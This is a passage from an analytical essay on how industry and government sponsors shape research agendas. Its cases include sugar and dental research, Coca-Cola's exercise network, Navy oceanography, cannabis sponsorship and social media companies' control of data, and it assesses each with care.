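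Public money mattered much more. In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to eradicate tooth decay within ten years. In 1967 its advisory council named three main areas of work: making mouth bacteria less harmful, delivering fluoride and changing people's diets. Robert Stephan, a scientist at the institute, was developing an animal test to show which common foods caused decay, and it could have ranked sugary foods among the worst.

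In 1968 the foundation reorganised as the International Sugar Research Foundation. It appointed a president who had once headed a grants section at the dental institute and moved to Bethesda, Maryland, near the National Institutes of Health. In October 1969 it convened its own panel on tooth decay. Eight of the nine members of the committee setting the government's research priorities took part. The foundation then sent the institute a report on what researchers should study.

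The institute issued its first call for research in 1971. Kearns and her co-authors compared the call with the industry's report line by line and found that 78% of the report had gone into the call, word for word or in paraphrase. The new priorities were fluoride, bacteria and additives that would make sugary food less harmful. They did not include ways of getting people to eat less sugar.

The 78% is the share of the industry's report that reappeared in the call, not the share of the call that came from the industry. Since government scientists sat on the industry's panel, the report may also have contained some of their own ideas. The change in priorities between 1967 and 1971 is better evidence of the industry's influence. Changing people's diets was one of three main areas in 1967, but by 1971 only the part about changing the food itself remained. Kearns and colleagues could not interview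 the people involved and relied on one source of industry papers, so they can't show who made the change or why. The institute might have dropped the subject anyway, because persuading people to eat fewer sweets is harder than adding fluoride to toothpaste.

The public funding agency's list of questions came to match the industry's, so the agency did not act as a rival sponsor in this case. This probably cost the industry very little compared with the research budget at stake.

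### A study that lost its money

The sugar foundation occasionally paid for research whose results might hurt it. In Project 259, which began in 1968, W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham compared ordinary and germ-free rats to investigate whether gut bacteria explain why sugar and starch affect blood fats differently. The foundation paid him $29,304 up to September 1970.

Two of Pover's findings were awkward for the industry. An early experiment suggested that rats fed sugar might have higher activity of an enzyme that other researchers had associated with bladder cancer. Then, in August 1970, he reported that germ-free rats on a high-sugar diet had much lower levels of triglycerides, a type of blood fat. If the levels rose once the same rats acquired ordinary bacteria, he wrote, the role of bacteria would be proven. He needed about 12 more weeks of funding, but in September the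 foundation's head of research rated the project's value to the industry as "nil", and the foundation did not pay for the extra weeks. Kearns and colleagues could find no published results.

The sugar industry had reason to worry about any hint that sugar might cause cancer. Under a 1958 US law, a food that caused cancer in animals lost its official status as generally safe. In October 1969, regulators applied this rule to cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, after rats on high doses developed bladder tumours.

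Nobody knows what Pover would have found. He had not yet fed the germ-free rats the starch diet, the most important comparison. Kearns and her co-authors say he may have failed to find another funder, or may have finished the work and got results no journal would publish. The official's "nil" could also mean that the work was of no practical use to sugar companies, regardless of its results.

The foundation had seen interim results when it stopped paying, so this looks more like influence than agenda-setting. The case is still valuable because historians can usually only guess at the details of a missing study, and here they know its design, its director and how many more weeks of funding it needed.

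### Sugar, fat and heart disease

The best-known sugar industry documents concern a 1967 *New England Journal of Medicine* review of research on diet and heart disease, written by the Harvard nutrition researchers Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) uses the sugar foundation's documents to show its part in the review. The foundation initiated and paid for the work, examined drafts and set out a clear aim of protecting sugar's reputation, according to Scientific American's summary of the findings, *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*.

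The historians Johns and Oppenheimer objected in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018) that this account got the order of events wrong. According to their case, as described in CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), the Harvard group had just completed a study funded by the dairy industry. It found that saturated fat, the kind in butter, raised cholesterol and that sugar had little effect, which dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry later heard about the findings and paid the group to review the literature and elaborate on the group's theories. By then the American Heart Association had already embraced the case against fat, while few experts supported the case against sugar. Food companies funded researchers on both sides, and the rules at the time did not require authors to disclose this funding.

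The two sides then argued in the letters pages of *Science*. Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz (2018) wrote in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* that the review applied a double standard, judging the evidence against sugar more harshly. They denied having concluded that the review meaningfully changed the course of dietary science. Johns and Oppenheimer replied by quoting interviews in which members of the team claimed that the review helped to derail discussion of sugar for decades. They added that nobody had shown the review would have been different without the sugar industry's money.

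The first dispute is about whether the review was sound, and the second is about what would have happened without the sugar companies' money. The historians have the stronger case on the second. The dairy-funded study fairly indicates what the Harvard group thought when sugar companies weren't paying, and its members had already shown that they would publish findings a sponsor disliked. But this doesn't answer the charge of a double standard. Researchers can apply one out of conviction, in which case the sponsor influenced the review by choosing them.

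The sugar industry paid for an additional review in a leading journal, but the review probably had little effect on a view that the American Heart Association already held.

*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025) reports that the sugar industry began funding Stare in 1944, along with Ancel Keys, a leading opponent of the view that sugar caused heart disease. If so, the industry knew these scientists long before it commissioned the review. However, the Harvard project that the paper lists from those years was about tooth decay, so the grant is weak evidence about a later opinion on heart disease. According to *In defense of sugar*, Stare also advised the foundation on studies challenging the effectiveness of artificial sweeteners. This question was also useful to the industry because a poor result would hurt its competitors.

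### Coca-Cola and the Global Energy Balance Network

A more recent case involved Coca-Cola. In August 2015, Anahad O'Connor reported in the *New York Times* that the company had given $1.5 million the previous year to start the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of academics who studied weight and exercise. The group argued that the public worried too much about the calories people eat and too little about the calories they burn.

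How much exercise affects weight is a reasonable question, and some of the network's leaders had long studied related ones. Steven Blair, of the University of South Carolina, had built his career on the benefits of physical fitness. Coca-Cola appears to have selected researchers whose interests suited it and to have set the agenda through its choice of subject. But Blair also said in a video for the network that there was virtually no compelling evidence for blaming fast food and sugary drinks. The group's research was on exercise, and other studies had already linked sugary drinks to weight gain.

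Emails that the Associated Press obtained later in 2015 showed that Coca-Cola had helped choose the group's leaders and had edited its mission statement. That November the University of Colorado's medical school returned $1 million to the company, and the network soon closed, citing a lack of resources. It had existed for little more than a year, so it can't have added much to the scientific literature. It mainly publicized other people's research, some of it funded by earlier Coca-Cola grants.

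### The US Navy and the ocean

A sponsor can narrow a field without having a product to defend. In *Science on a Mission*, Naomi Oreskes (2021) examines what happened to American oceanography when the US Navy became its main patron in the mid-twentieth century. The Navy wanted to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones. Sound travels much farther than light in seawater, and changes in temperature, salinity and pressure bend its path. The Navy therefore had good reason to pay for measurements of all three, surveys of the sea floor and studies of deep currents.

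These subjects flourished, and some discoveries had nothing to do with submarines. The Navy paid for *Alvin*, the small research submersible from which scientists in 1977 observed hot springs on the Pacific floor and the communities of animals living around them.

The study of marine life fared less well. Oreskes argues that Navy-funded scientists came to think of the ocean mainly as something sound passes through, and much less as a place where animals live. In the 1990s, a group of oceanographers proposed to measure global warming by sending loud, low-pitched sounds across the Pacific. When members of the public asked what the noise would do to whales, the oceanographers had no good answer, because few researchers had studied the question.

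It's less clear that marine biology lost anything. Without the Navy, the United States would probably have had far fewer oceanographers and ships, and nobody knows whether a smaller, civilian field would have spent more on whales. The Navy may have added physics to the literature without removing any biology. But a field that grows mainly in one area trains its students in that area, and they later choose the next questions. The Navy also did a different kind of damage by classifying much of what its researchers learned about the shape of the sea floor. This was influence too, because it restricted what they could publish.

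### Governments and public health research

Few studies examine how governments shape public health research. Senior, Teimouri and colleagues (2025), in *How governments influence public health research*, searched databases and unpublished reports and found 6,890 documents, of which only 17 met their criteria. Most of the 17 came from the United Kingdom or Australia. They described 126 ways in which governments had influenced research, such as delaying publication, controlling access to data and threatening the loss of contracts. Thirteen of the documents reported mainly negative influence, though the researchers suspect that people are more likely to write about bad experiences.

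The review examines the research process and deliberately leaves out the research agenda, which it defines as the choice of topics and questions. Some of its 17 documents still contain evidence on agendas. One suggests that the Australian government's demand for evidence to support its childhood obesity policies may have narrowed research in New South Wales to certain topics and methods. Another describes how British government involvement steered work on health inequalities towards causes close to the individual and produced less challenging policy ideas. In a third, on the evaluation of British government programmes, officials got the research outcomes they wanted while the integrity of the research survived. This is very close to agenda-setting, but a reviewer looking for misconduct would find little to report.

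Government direction can also help. In a programme on blood-borne viruses and sexually transmitted infections in New South Wales, officials worked with researchers to set priorities, which made the results more likely to be used. It is reasonable for a ministry to ask for answers it can act on, but when it is the only large funder, researchers have nowhere else to take questions it would rather not ask. Senior and colleagues also write that researchers who deal with policymakers for years may unconsciously start proposing projects that policymakers like.

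### Which records survive, and what they leave out

The available documents give a lopsided picture of research sponsors. The tobacco files became public through court cases, and the sugar papers survived because a professor kept his mail. Many of Coca-Cola's emails became public because the academics who corresponded with the company worked for state universities, which must answer requests for public records. Historians will find little about a company that gives only to private universities, faces no lawsuits and has advisers who throw away their correspondence.

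Even in frank memos, officers of a trade association have reason to exaggerate what they achieve, because they are writing to the companies that pay their salaries. In February 1970, after President Nixon endorsed the new dental programme, the sugar foundation circulated a celebratory report to its advisers. The foundation's share of the credit, however, is its own estimate.

Historians then choose which of the papers to emphasize. Johns and Oppenheimer complain that researchers who studied the sugar industry's papers described every contact with the industry in detail but treated the dairy industry's money as irrelevant. Anyone who works from one industry's archive is tempted to do the same, because the archive is mostly about that industry and mentions its rivals only occasionally. The dairy industry's files from the 1960s, if they survive, might show whether its officials tried to pay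 for a more favorable review.

The studies that researchers would otherwise have done are hard to find in archives, and memos about motive rarely mention them. Lists of priorities from before a sponsor got involved are more useful, as the dental institute's 1967 list shows. Rejected applications are also useful because each one records a question that somebody wanted to study and a sponsor declined to fund. Some of those applicants will have found money elsewhere, as Pover hoped to, and their later publications would show what the first sponsor had turned down.

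## Counting topics by sponsor in food and health research

Internal documents cover only the few companies whose records survived. There are far more published studies, and many name their funders, so researchers can sort a few hundred of them by topic and compare the sponsored ones with the rest.

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018), the scoping review that Bero worked on, collected the counts that existed by September 2017. The reviewers searched three databases, checked the reference lists of the studies they found and asked experts for more. They included original research and systematic reviews from any field, in any language and with any design, if the work examined how industry sponsorship affects research agendas. They excluded editorials, letters and commentaries; studies that dealt only with sponsors' effects on methods,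 results or conclusions; and studies that did not separate industry money from other funding.

Thirty-six articles met these rules. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that industry tends to favour topics connected with products it can sell. Seven used internal documents, and ten used surveys or interviews. Two of the reviewers independently graded the evidence on an Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine scale, which ranks randomised trials near the top for questions about cause and effect. None of the 36 studies assigned sponsors to researchers at random.

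Fabbri and her co-authors concluded that corporate interests can drive research agendas away from the questions most relevant to public health. "Can" seems the right word, because a snapshot of topics does not show what the field would have studied otherwise. The documents do show companies trying to do this, and the counts match what we would expect if they succeeded.

The surveys and interviews are evidence of researchers' perceptions. Researchers generally knew that sponsors might affect their priorities. *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (University of Sydney, 2018) reports that their views of industry's proper role tended to match whether they accepted its money. Alcohol researchers have voiced serious concerns for decades, but *Alcohol industry involvement in science* (McCambridge and Mialon, 2018) found few studies that tested whether those concerns were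 justified.

### Food companies and obesity

Fabbri's group made two counts of published research on nutrition and obesity. One of them, *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues, 2017), covered 213 randomised trials from 17 Cochrane reviews of nutrition interventions for obesity. The researchers recorded who paid for each trial and whether it changed nutrients, foods or whole dietary patterns. Trials that changed nutrients as part of a lower-calorie diet made up 44.2% of the total, while only 11.3% tested changes in foods and 0.9% (two trials) tested dietary patterns.

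Of the trials that the food industry sponsored, 66.7% manipulated specific nutrients. This focus suits companies because they can add a nutrient such as fibre to a cereal and advertise it, but they can't own a dietary pattern such as the Mediterranean diet.

Fabbri and her co-authors also report that 33.1% of industry-funded trials addressed dietary behaviours, compared with 66.9% of other trials, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.002). These percentages add up to exactly 100, which would be a coincidence if they described separate groups of trials. They may instead be shares of the dietary-behaviour trials, with industry funding a third and others the rest. In that case, readers would also need to know what share of all the trials industry funded. If it was a third, funding a third of the behaviour trials would show no preference. The low P value suggests a real difference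 on either reading, but industry's trials may not have been half as likely to address behaviour.

Few of the trials focused on how processed the food was, regardless of who funded them. Food companies have an obvious reason to avoid that question, but their grants alone cannot explain why trials with other sponsors also rarely focused on it.

The other count found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded studies and the others. Fabbri, Chartres and Bero (2017), in a paper with the same main title, examined 121 cohort studies of nutrition and obesity published between 2010 and 2016. A cohort study follows a group of people over time without assigning them a diet. Half the studies analysed a single food or food group, 18.2% included dietary patterns and 17.4% focused on specific nutrients. Highly processed foods came up in 48.8%.

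This null result is weak evidence that sponsors had no effect, because only ten of the studies (8.3%) disclosed food-industry money. When ten studies are compared with a little over a hundred others, a gap has to reach roughly 32 percentage points to be statistically significant. If half of the other studies considered highly processed foods, the difference would be significant only if at least nine of the ten sponsored studies did not. Fabbri and her co-authors list the small number of sponsored studies as a limitation.

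Nutrition journals normally contain few industry-funded articles. Sacks, Riesenberg and colleagues (2020), in *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles*, checked 1,461 articles published in ten leading nutrition journals in 2018. The food industry had declared involvement in 13.4% of them and directly funded 8.2%. At that rate, a researcher would have to read about 1,200 articles to find 100 that the industry had funded. The choice of journals also matters, since industry was involved in 28.3% of the articles in *The Journal of Nutrition* but only 3.8% of those in *Paediatric Obesity*.

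Because the published literature disclosed so little industry money, Fabbri, Taylor Holland and Bero started with the sponsors. For *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda* (Cambridge University Press), they searched the websites of ten multinational food and drink companies for research projects, then looked for the resulting papers. Only Coca-Cola and the Mars Center for Cocoa Health Science listed projects in enough detail. Their 37 projects had produced 204 publications, of which 40.7% focused on physical activity, 22.1% on particular nutrients and around 10% on research integrity or research methods.

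Akl and Khamis say the same study found that 40% of projects focused on lack of physical activity and 10% on highly processed foods. The researchers' own summary also gives the 40% figure, but as a share of publications. It gives no figure for processed foods, and the only category near 10% is research integrity and methods. The contrast between 40% and 10% is therefore less reliable than the 40% figure alone.

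The 40% figure also has problems. It combines Coca-Cola with a chocolate maker's cocoa institute, which has little reason to study exercise, so Coca-Cola's own share was probably higher. Each project led to between five and six papers on average, and a single large exercise study could have produced many of the roughly 83 exercise papers. The eight companies that disclosed too little may have had different interests. Most importantly, the study has no comparison group, so it does not show what share of obesity research without company money was about exercise.

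Akl and Khamis also cite a study of Spanish health organisations that Coca-Cola funded between 2010 and 2016. It found that 70% of the organisations' articles served the company's marketing strategy by focusing on inactivity instead of sugar as a cause of obesity. Deciding whether an article serves a marketing strategy takes more judgement than deciding whether it is about exercise, and a coder who suspects the company may classify more articles as serving its strategy.

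Counting papers also gives a cheap survey the same weight as a very large trial. McCambridge and Mialon cite reports that five global alcohol producers provided about two-thirds of the money for a $100 million trial of whether alcohol might benefit the heart, and a count of topics would include that trial as one study.

### Cannabis in Canada

Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018, which let researchers watch a new industry begin to sponsor science. Grundy, Imahori and colleagues (2023), in *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, started with 50 prominent Canadian companies and identified their subsidiaries. They searched the conflict-of-interest statements in PubMed, the main index of medical articles, for 254 company names.

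In 156 articles, authors declared company support or some other tie, and Tilray or Canopy Growth appeared in a large share of the declarations. Only 54 of the articles reported company support for the study itself. More than half of the 156 (84) did not mention cannabis in the title or abstract. Many of these were by large teams with long lists of ties to drug and biomedical companies, one of which sold cannabis. Counting every declared tie as sponsorship would therefore have credited the cannabis industry with a lot of research it had little to do with.

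Two coders independently gave each of the remaining 72 articles a single main topic, using categories that they developed as they read. Sixteen articles (22%) examined cannabis as a treatment, most often for chronic pain. Ten (14%) were about harm reduction, mainly the use of cannabis in place of other drugs, and another ten covered safety and harms, such as impaired driving. Six were animal studies, and only two concerned the treatment of people with cannabis use disorder. (The article's text gives 15 treatment studies, but its table gives 16, which is the number that makes the categories add up to 72.)

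Grundy and colleagues did not count the topics of cannabis research without company ties, so the share of articles on safety and harms, 10 of 72, could be lower or higher than in independent research. Assigning each article a single topic also affects the shares, since a paper on replacing opioids with cannabis for pain could count as either treatment or harm reduction.

Canadian companies can also affect which questions get studied without paying for anything. Canada regulates cannabis as a drug, and researchers may not use ordinary shop products in clinical trials because they do not meet the required manufacturing standard. Researchers depend on companies to supply cannabis that does. Among the articles with human participants, 12 tested a cannabis intervention, and 7 of those had company support, mostly donated products. A company could prevent a trial it disliked by not supplying the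 drug, and a count of published topics would not show the refusal. Grundy and colleagues also cite a 2022 newspaper report that growers had largely stopped funding research because of poor profits and discouraging regulations. Some questions may therefore have gone unstudied because companies were not interested in research.

### Effects on everyone else's topics

Counts like these cover only studies with a declared company link, or compare them with studies that have none. Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* that this misses indirect effects. A leading university that works with a drug company may adopt some of the company's priorities and unintentionally pass them on to universities that have no dealings with the company. Surveys may miss this too, because researchers don't always notice what has affected their choice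 of topic.

Suppose that without industry money, 40% of the studies in a field would be about drugs. Companies then start paying for research, and 70% of the studies they fund are about drugs. University researchers follow the trend, and the share among unsponsored studies rises to 55%. The share among sponsored studies is now 15 points higher than among unsponsored studies, but 30 points higher than the original level. Comparing the two groups misses half of the difference because the unsponsored studies have changed too.

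To get around this, Testoni and colleagues ignored funding and examined 95,415 articles published from 1999 to 2018 in the 30 most cited health and biomedical journals. They extracted the 500 most common phrases of up to five words from the titles, keywords and abstracts, removed those unrelated to biomedicine and sorted the remaining 320 by subject. About 40% of the most frequent phrases concerned molecules and cells, 15% cancer and 8% the heart and blood vessels. Categories such as pathogens and the environment each accounted for 1% or less.

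Testoni and colleagues also mapped which institutions published together. Five large drug companies appeared on the map of the 200 leading institutions in each decade, and their direct links to other institutions grew from 15 in the first decade to 32 in the second. Roche's links grew from 1 to 11. They infer that the companies help set the agenda for the whole field.

That inference goes further than the evidence, because joint papers show that companies and universities work together but not who persuaded whom to study cancer. Public agencies and charities also spend heavily on cancer, and companies may have followed them. Roche was still not very central in the second decade. It scored 0.003 on a standard measure of how often an institution lies on the shortest path between two others, while the University of London scored 0.062. Testoni and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine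 who funded the papers.

Their way of counting may also exaggerate the imbalance. Six of the 30 journals specialise in cancer, so cancer was always likely to account for a large share of the phrases. They also excluded single words, so "breast cancer" counts on its own but "malaria" and "tuberculosis" count only in longer phrases, which may understate research on infections. However, they report similar results from a different set of leading journals.

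The objection still holds, even though this study can't measure how much company priorities spread. Earlier studies cited by Testoni and colleagues disagree on whether they do. Some found that industry collaboration had biased academic agendas, while others found that commercial ties had not skewed them much.

### What a gap in topics can prove

A difference in topics between sponsored and unsponsored studies, like a difference in results, does not show whether funding changed what researchers studied or went to people already studying those topics. Suppose 100 obesity researchers each produce one study a year, 30 on exercise and 70 on diet. A soda company then pays for 20 studies, all on exercise. The company could have funded people who already study exercise, persuaded diet researchers to switch, or hired newcomers.

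| How the company gets its 20 exercise studies | Exercise share of other studies | Exercise share of the whole field | Studies on diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| It funds 20 people who already study exercise | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 70 |
| It pays 20 diet researchers to switch | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 |
| It pays 20 newcomers | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 120 (about 42%) | 70 |

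In each case, all of the company's studies are about exercise. The gap between its studies and everyone else's is widest, at 87.5 points, when the company has not changed the field's mix of topics, and narrowest, at 62.5 points, when the field has lost 20 studies on diet. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Holman and Bruner's simulation suggests that even funding people who already study exercise may do harm.

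Natural experiments with grants can sometimes distinguish these cases. Topic counts in research on social media and AI have the same weakness.

Differences in topic can also look like differences in results. Sacks and colleagues found that 55.6% of articles with food-industry involvement had findings favourable to the industry, compared with 9.7% of a random sample of other articles from the same journals. The two groups didn't necessarily study the same questions. An article about children's sleep, for example, can't favour a food product, so it counts as neutral or not applicable and lowers the favourable share of its group. If unsponsored researchers study such subjects more often, part of the gap comes from their choice of topic, not from how anyone analysed the data.

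Companies also have ordinary reasons to study their own products. They know the product best, they often hold the data, and regulators may require them to test it. Bero said in the University of Sydney's statement that it is self-evident that industries will fund research on their own products or to support their own positions, but that these are not always aligned with public health. Company funding could even be useful, because if Mars pays for research on cocoa, public agencies can spend their money on something else. This works only if they spend it on the questions that companies avoid, and if readers realise that most of the cocoa papers come from a chocolate maker.

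Topics that have little to do with the sponsor's product seem more revealing. Coca-Cola's interest in its own products does not explain why so many of the papers were about physical activity. The tobacco companies' Center for Indoor Air Research is a clearer case. Bero told the National Academies workshop that none of the center's peer-reviewed projects focused on second-hand smoke. They examined questions such as whether carpets give off harmful gases or office plants improve the air. The center also funded projects on second-hand smoke, but those bypassed peer review and the scientific literature and ended up in court cases.

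Bero's other example, the gambling industry, is harder to judge. The research it funds tends to emphasise psychological and genetic traits that make people prone to addiction. This draws attention away from the design of the games, but knowing who is at risk could also help protect them.

### What the shares ought to be

Counts of nutrition topics judge whether sponsored research is skewed by comparing it with unsponsored studies, but unsponsored studies vary a great deal among themselves. Nearly half of the cohort studies considered highly processed foods, while trials rarely examined food processing, whoever funded them. Cohort researchers can ask people about anything they eat, but trial researchers have to change people's diets, and changing one nutrient is probably easier than changing the whole diet. A company that funded mostly trials would therefore seem to avoid processed foods even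 if it chose topics the same way other trial funders do.

Unsponsored research may also already reflect a sponsor's priorities. This may have happened when the US government's dental research priorities came to match the sugar industry's.

Testoni and colleagues instead use the leading causes of death as a benchmark. Cancer and cardiovascular disease are among the top ten worldwide, so the team expected many studies of both. Respiratory, diarrhoeal and infectious diseases also kill many people but were severely under-represented in the leading journals. This benchmark has the advantage of not depending on what other researchers study.

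Whether research matches disease burden depends on how one measures the burden. A count of deaths gives a child who dies of diarrhoea the same weight as a 90-year-old who dies of heart failure, while a count of lost years of life gives the child far more. A large burden also does not always call for more laboratory research. Cheap rehydration treatment already prevents many deaths from diarrhoea, and the more useful studies might be about getting it to families, which molecular biology journals would rarely publish. Nor does disease burden help in choosing between questions about the same disease. It may be a reason to fund more research on obesity, but it does not show how to divide the money between studies of exercise and studies of soda.

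Another possibility is to ask the people the research is supposed to help. Grundy and colleagues report that leaders in Canada's Black communities, which suffered disproportionately from cannabis prosecutions, have proposed a research agenda led by Black researchers that would address structural issues and collect data by race. The company-linked studies do poorly by this standard. Of the 87 empirical studies with human participants, only 39 reported race or ethnicity, and in 32 of those most participants were white. None of the 14 topic categories for the cannabis articles is about arrests or convictions, although the three articles on the effects of legalisation may touch on them. But PubMed mainly covers biomedical research, so the search would probably have missed most studies of policing, regardless of who paid for them.

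## Counting topics by sponsor in technology and AI research

The food and cannabis counts depended on authors declaring who had paid them. Social media researchers often declare nothing, so anyone who wants to compare their topics must first find out which of them have ties to social media companies.

### Ties between social media researchers and companies

Cailin O'Connor, who modelled industrial distraction with Freeborn, and three collaborators counted topics by sponsor in 295 papers on social media from top journals and published the results in January 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, describes the work as a follow-up to the team's 2025 paper on industry influence.

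The four researchers searched public records for earlier funding, collaboration or employment that linked a paper's authors to the industry, and they checked every tie by hand. They found that 49% of the papers, or about 145, had a tie that the authors should have disclosed, but only about one paper in five mentioned any. When they also counted the ties of journal editors and peer reviewers, only about one paper in five seemed free of industry connections. Most of the ties belonged to a small group of scientists with long-standing company relationships.

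A tie in this sense is weaker than sponsorship, because the company may not have paid for the paper. The team declared, for example, that one of its four members was named on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received no funding for the work, and that Google and Meta paid for accommodation for some of them at conferences. But public records don't show unrestricted gifts, shares, consulting or collaborations that led to no publication, so the researchers treat their estimate as a lower bound.

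Bibliographic coupling, which links two papers when they cite the same sources, sorted the papers into five topic clusters. Ties to industry were over-represented in the cluster on how users share misinformation and sparse in the cluster on platform dynamics, meaning the effects of the platforms themselves. Research on platform dynamics is more likely than research on user sharing to reveal harm that a company could fix only by changing its product.

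The theory of industrial distraction predicts this pattern, and the team calls its results consistent with the theory. O'Connor had helped to develop the theory, so she had reason to expect the pattern. Expectations have less influence when papers are grouped by their references than when coders sort them by hand, as in the cannabis studies, but somebody still had to name the clusters and judge which one threatened the companies. The team has not released its data, because it could not hide the scientists' identities. Another group could rebuild the data from public sources, though that would take a lot of work.

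Papers on sharing misinformation received about half as many academic citations each as papers on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two clusters had similar totals. The misinformation cluster received considerably more total attention in the news, on social media and in other public discussion. If company money accounts for the extra papers, it brought a topic that scientists found less interesting about as many citations as platform dynamics, and more public attention.

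The researchers say they cannot tell whether companies shifted scientists' priorities or supported scientists who already preferred the topic. It is also unclear whether ties help scientists become prominent or prominent scientists attract ties. Only a small group had lasting relationships with companies, which makes it plausible that companies chose scientists who already preferred the topic. Comparing what those scientists studied before and after their first dealings with a company would help test this, as Holman and Bruner were able to do for one cardiologist.

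### Data access as a way to set the agenda

A company can affect which questions get studied without paying anyone. Canadian cannabis companies could do it by declining to supply a trial. Technology companies have far more of this power because they hold records of what people do on their products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how researchers' access to these records has shrunk. In the mid-2010s, most social media companies let researchers collect large amounts of data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to request data from each other. The companies began to restrict this after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Meta has since closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used, and X has ended its affordable academic options.

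Even the more generous data-access arrangements mostly covered what users posted, shared and liked. They gave little information about what users saw, and almost none about how the ranking systems chose it or how the company moderated content. A researcher could study which people share false stories, but rarely how often the platform had shown them those stories. This restriction applies equally to researchers funded entirely by public grants, so it could tilt a field towards studying user behaviour even if no company funded any research.

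However, the lack of data probably does not explain why ties were sparse in research on platform dynamics. If scientists formed ties mainly to get data, we would expect the most ties where only the company has the data, but O'Connor's team found the opposite. The companies may have been less willing to collaborate on questions about platform dynamics.

Some conditions on access affect the answer as well as the question. The APIs typically require researchers to delete any content the company has removed. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 posts are harmful and the platform later removes 40 of them. A researcher who complies will find 10 harmful posts among 960, or about 1%, although 5% of the original posts were harmful. By the boundary rule this is influence, because the question stays the same but the answer is biased. Breaking the terms is risky. Facebook demanded that a New York University project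 stop collecting data on advertisements without its authorisation, and X told some researchers to delete all their data or pay $42,000 a month.

Companies may also choose which outside researchers they work with. The independent observer of a large study of the 2020 US election called its arrangement with Meta "independence by permission". Meta worked with two academic leads who already had ties to the company. The leads picked their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data-sharing project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design.

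Such collaborations can produce evidence that nobody else could. Qubit's *A fizetett politikai hirdetésekkel nem lehet hatékonyan szavazótábort bővíteni* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes an experiment led by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow. With Meta's help, the researchers recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and removed political advertisements from one group's feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. This had no effect on people's political knowledge, polarisation, participation or opinions of the candidates. Most presidential advertisements had targeted a party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for donations.

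This experiment gives a valuable answer to the narrow question of what happens to individuals who see no political advertisements for six weeks while everyone else carries on as before. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that such experiments can miss harms that take years to develop or that arise only across a whole society. The result may reassure legislators, but it is not obviously convenient for Meta, which sells political advertising and would rather not tell its customers that the advertisements change few minds.

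During the 2020 project's study period, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, and the published papers did not disclose them. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, published a commentary on how the measures affected an experiment with the news feed. Meta had altered its usual algorithm to favour reliable news, which changed the control condition, and it reversed the change in March 2021. The drop in misinformation exposure recorded in the experiment was therefore probably due to the temporary settings. Meta told the journal *Science* that it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time.

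Researchers who depend on a platform's data often also adopt its definitions. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a critique of research collaborations with platforms, warns that relying on a platform's classifiers and categories makes findings harder to replicate. If a company uses its software to determine which posts count as misinformation, it also helps frame the research question.

In a current project, Meta is providing data on teenage users to four laboratories chosen with the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. The laboratories may not ask for the specific content that the teenagers saw or shared. There are good privacy reasons for this restriction, but Meta's own staff had already found that 10.5% of what appeared in the feeds of teenagers with body image problems was related to eating disorders, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The laboratories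 can study how time spent on the platform relates to well-being, but not the kind of exposure that Meta's staff had found worrying.

Public money is unlikely to close the gap on its own. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, mostly to build products. US federal grants for studying misinformation and disinformation totaled $267 million over four years, which averaged about 0.15% of Meta's 2024 R&D spending per year.

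### What Meta's files add

Four Meta employees have alleged that the company's lawyers advised its researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual reality devices, because of regulatory concerns. If they are right, this is agenda-setting inside a company, because the lawyers steered researchers away from collecting data that could leak. They also allege that Meta deleted evidence it already had, which would be influence over existing evidence rather than agenda-setting. Meta says that any deletions protected the privacy of minors.

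More documents became public in October 2026 through a lawsuit over harm to young users. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, reads them as containing explicit plans to design studies to favour Meta. She is a critic of the industry, and her reading concerns Meta's plans, so it doesn't yet show what researchers published.

Other plans in the files seem to have come to nothing. *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) reports that one executive hoped to get "Gellman", presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman, to write an attack on Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for anxiety among children. Gelman says nobody at Meta ever contacted him about Haidt. Newspaper coverage also cast suspicion on the psychologist Candice Odgers, who disputes Haidt's claims. Odgers (2026) replies in *No. I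 was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her to shape what she says. Heer found nothing in the notes that referred to Odgers directly. A scientist may reach conclusions that suit a company without its help, which is a reason to count ties from records and never from the scientist's opinions.

### Who pays for AI research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) uses acknowledgements to identify the funders of about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, public and non-profit bodies funded 51%, and the rest acknowledged no funding. The companies' share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% by 2022.

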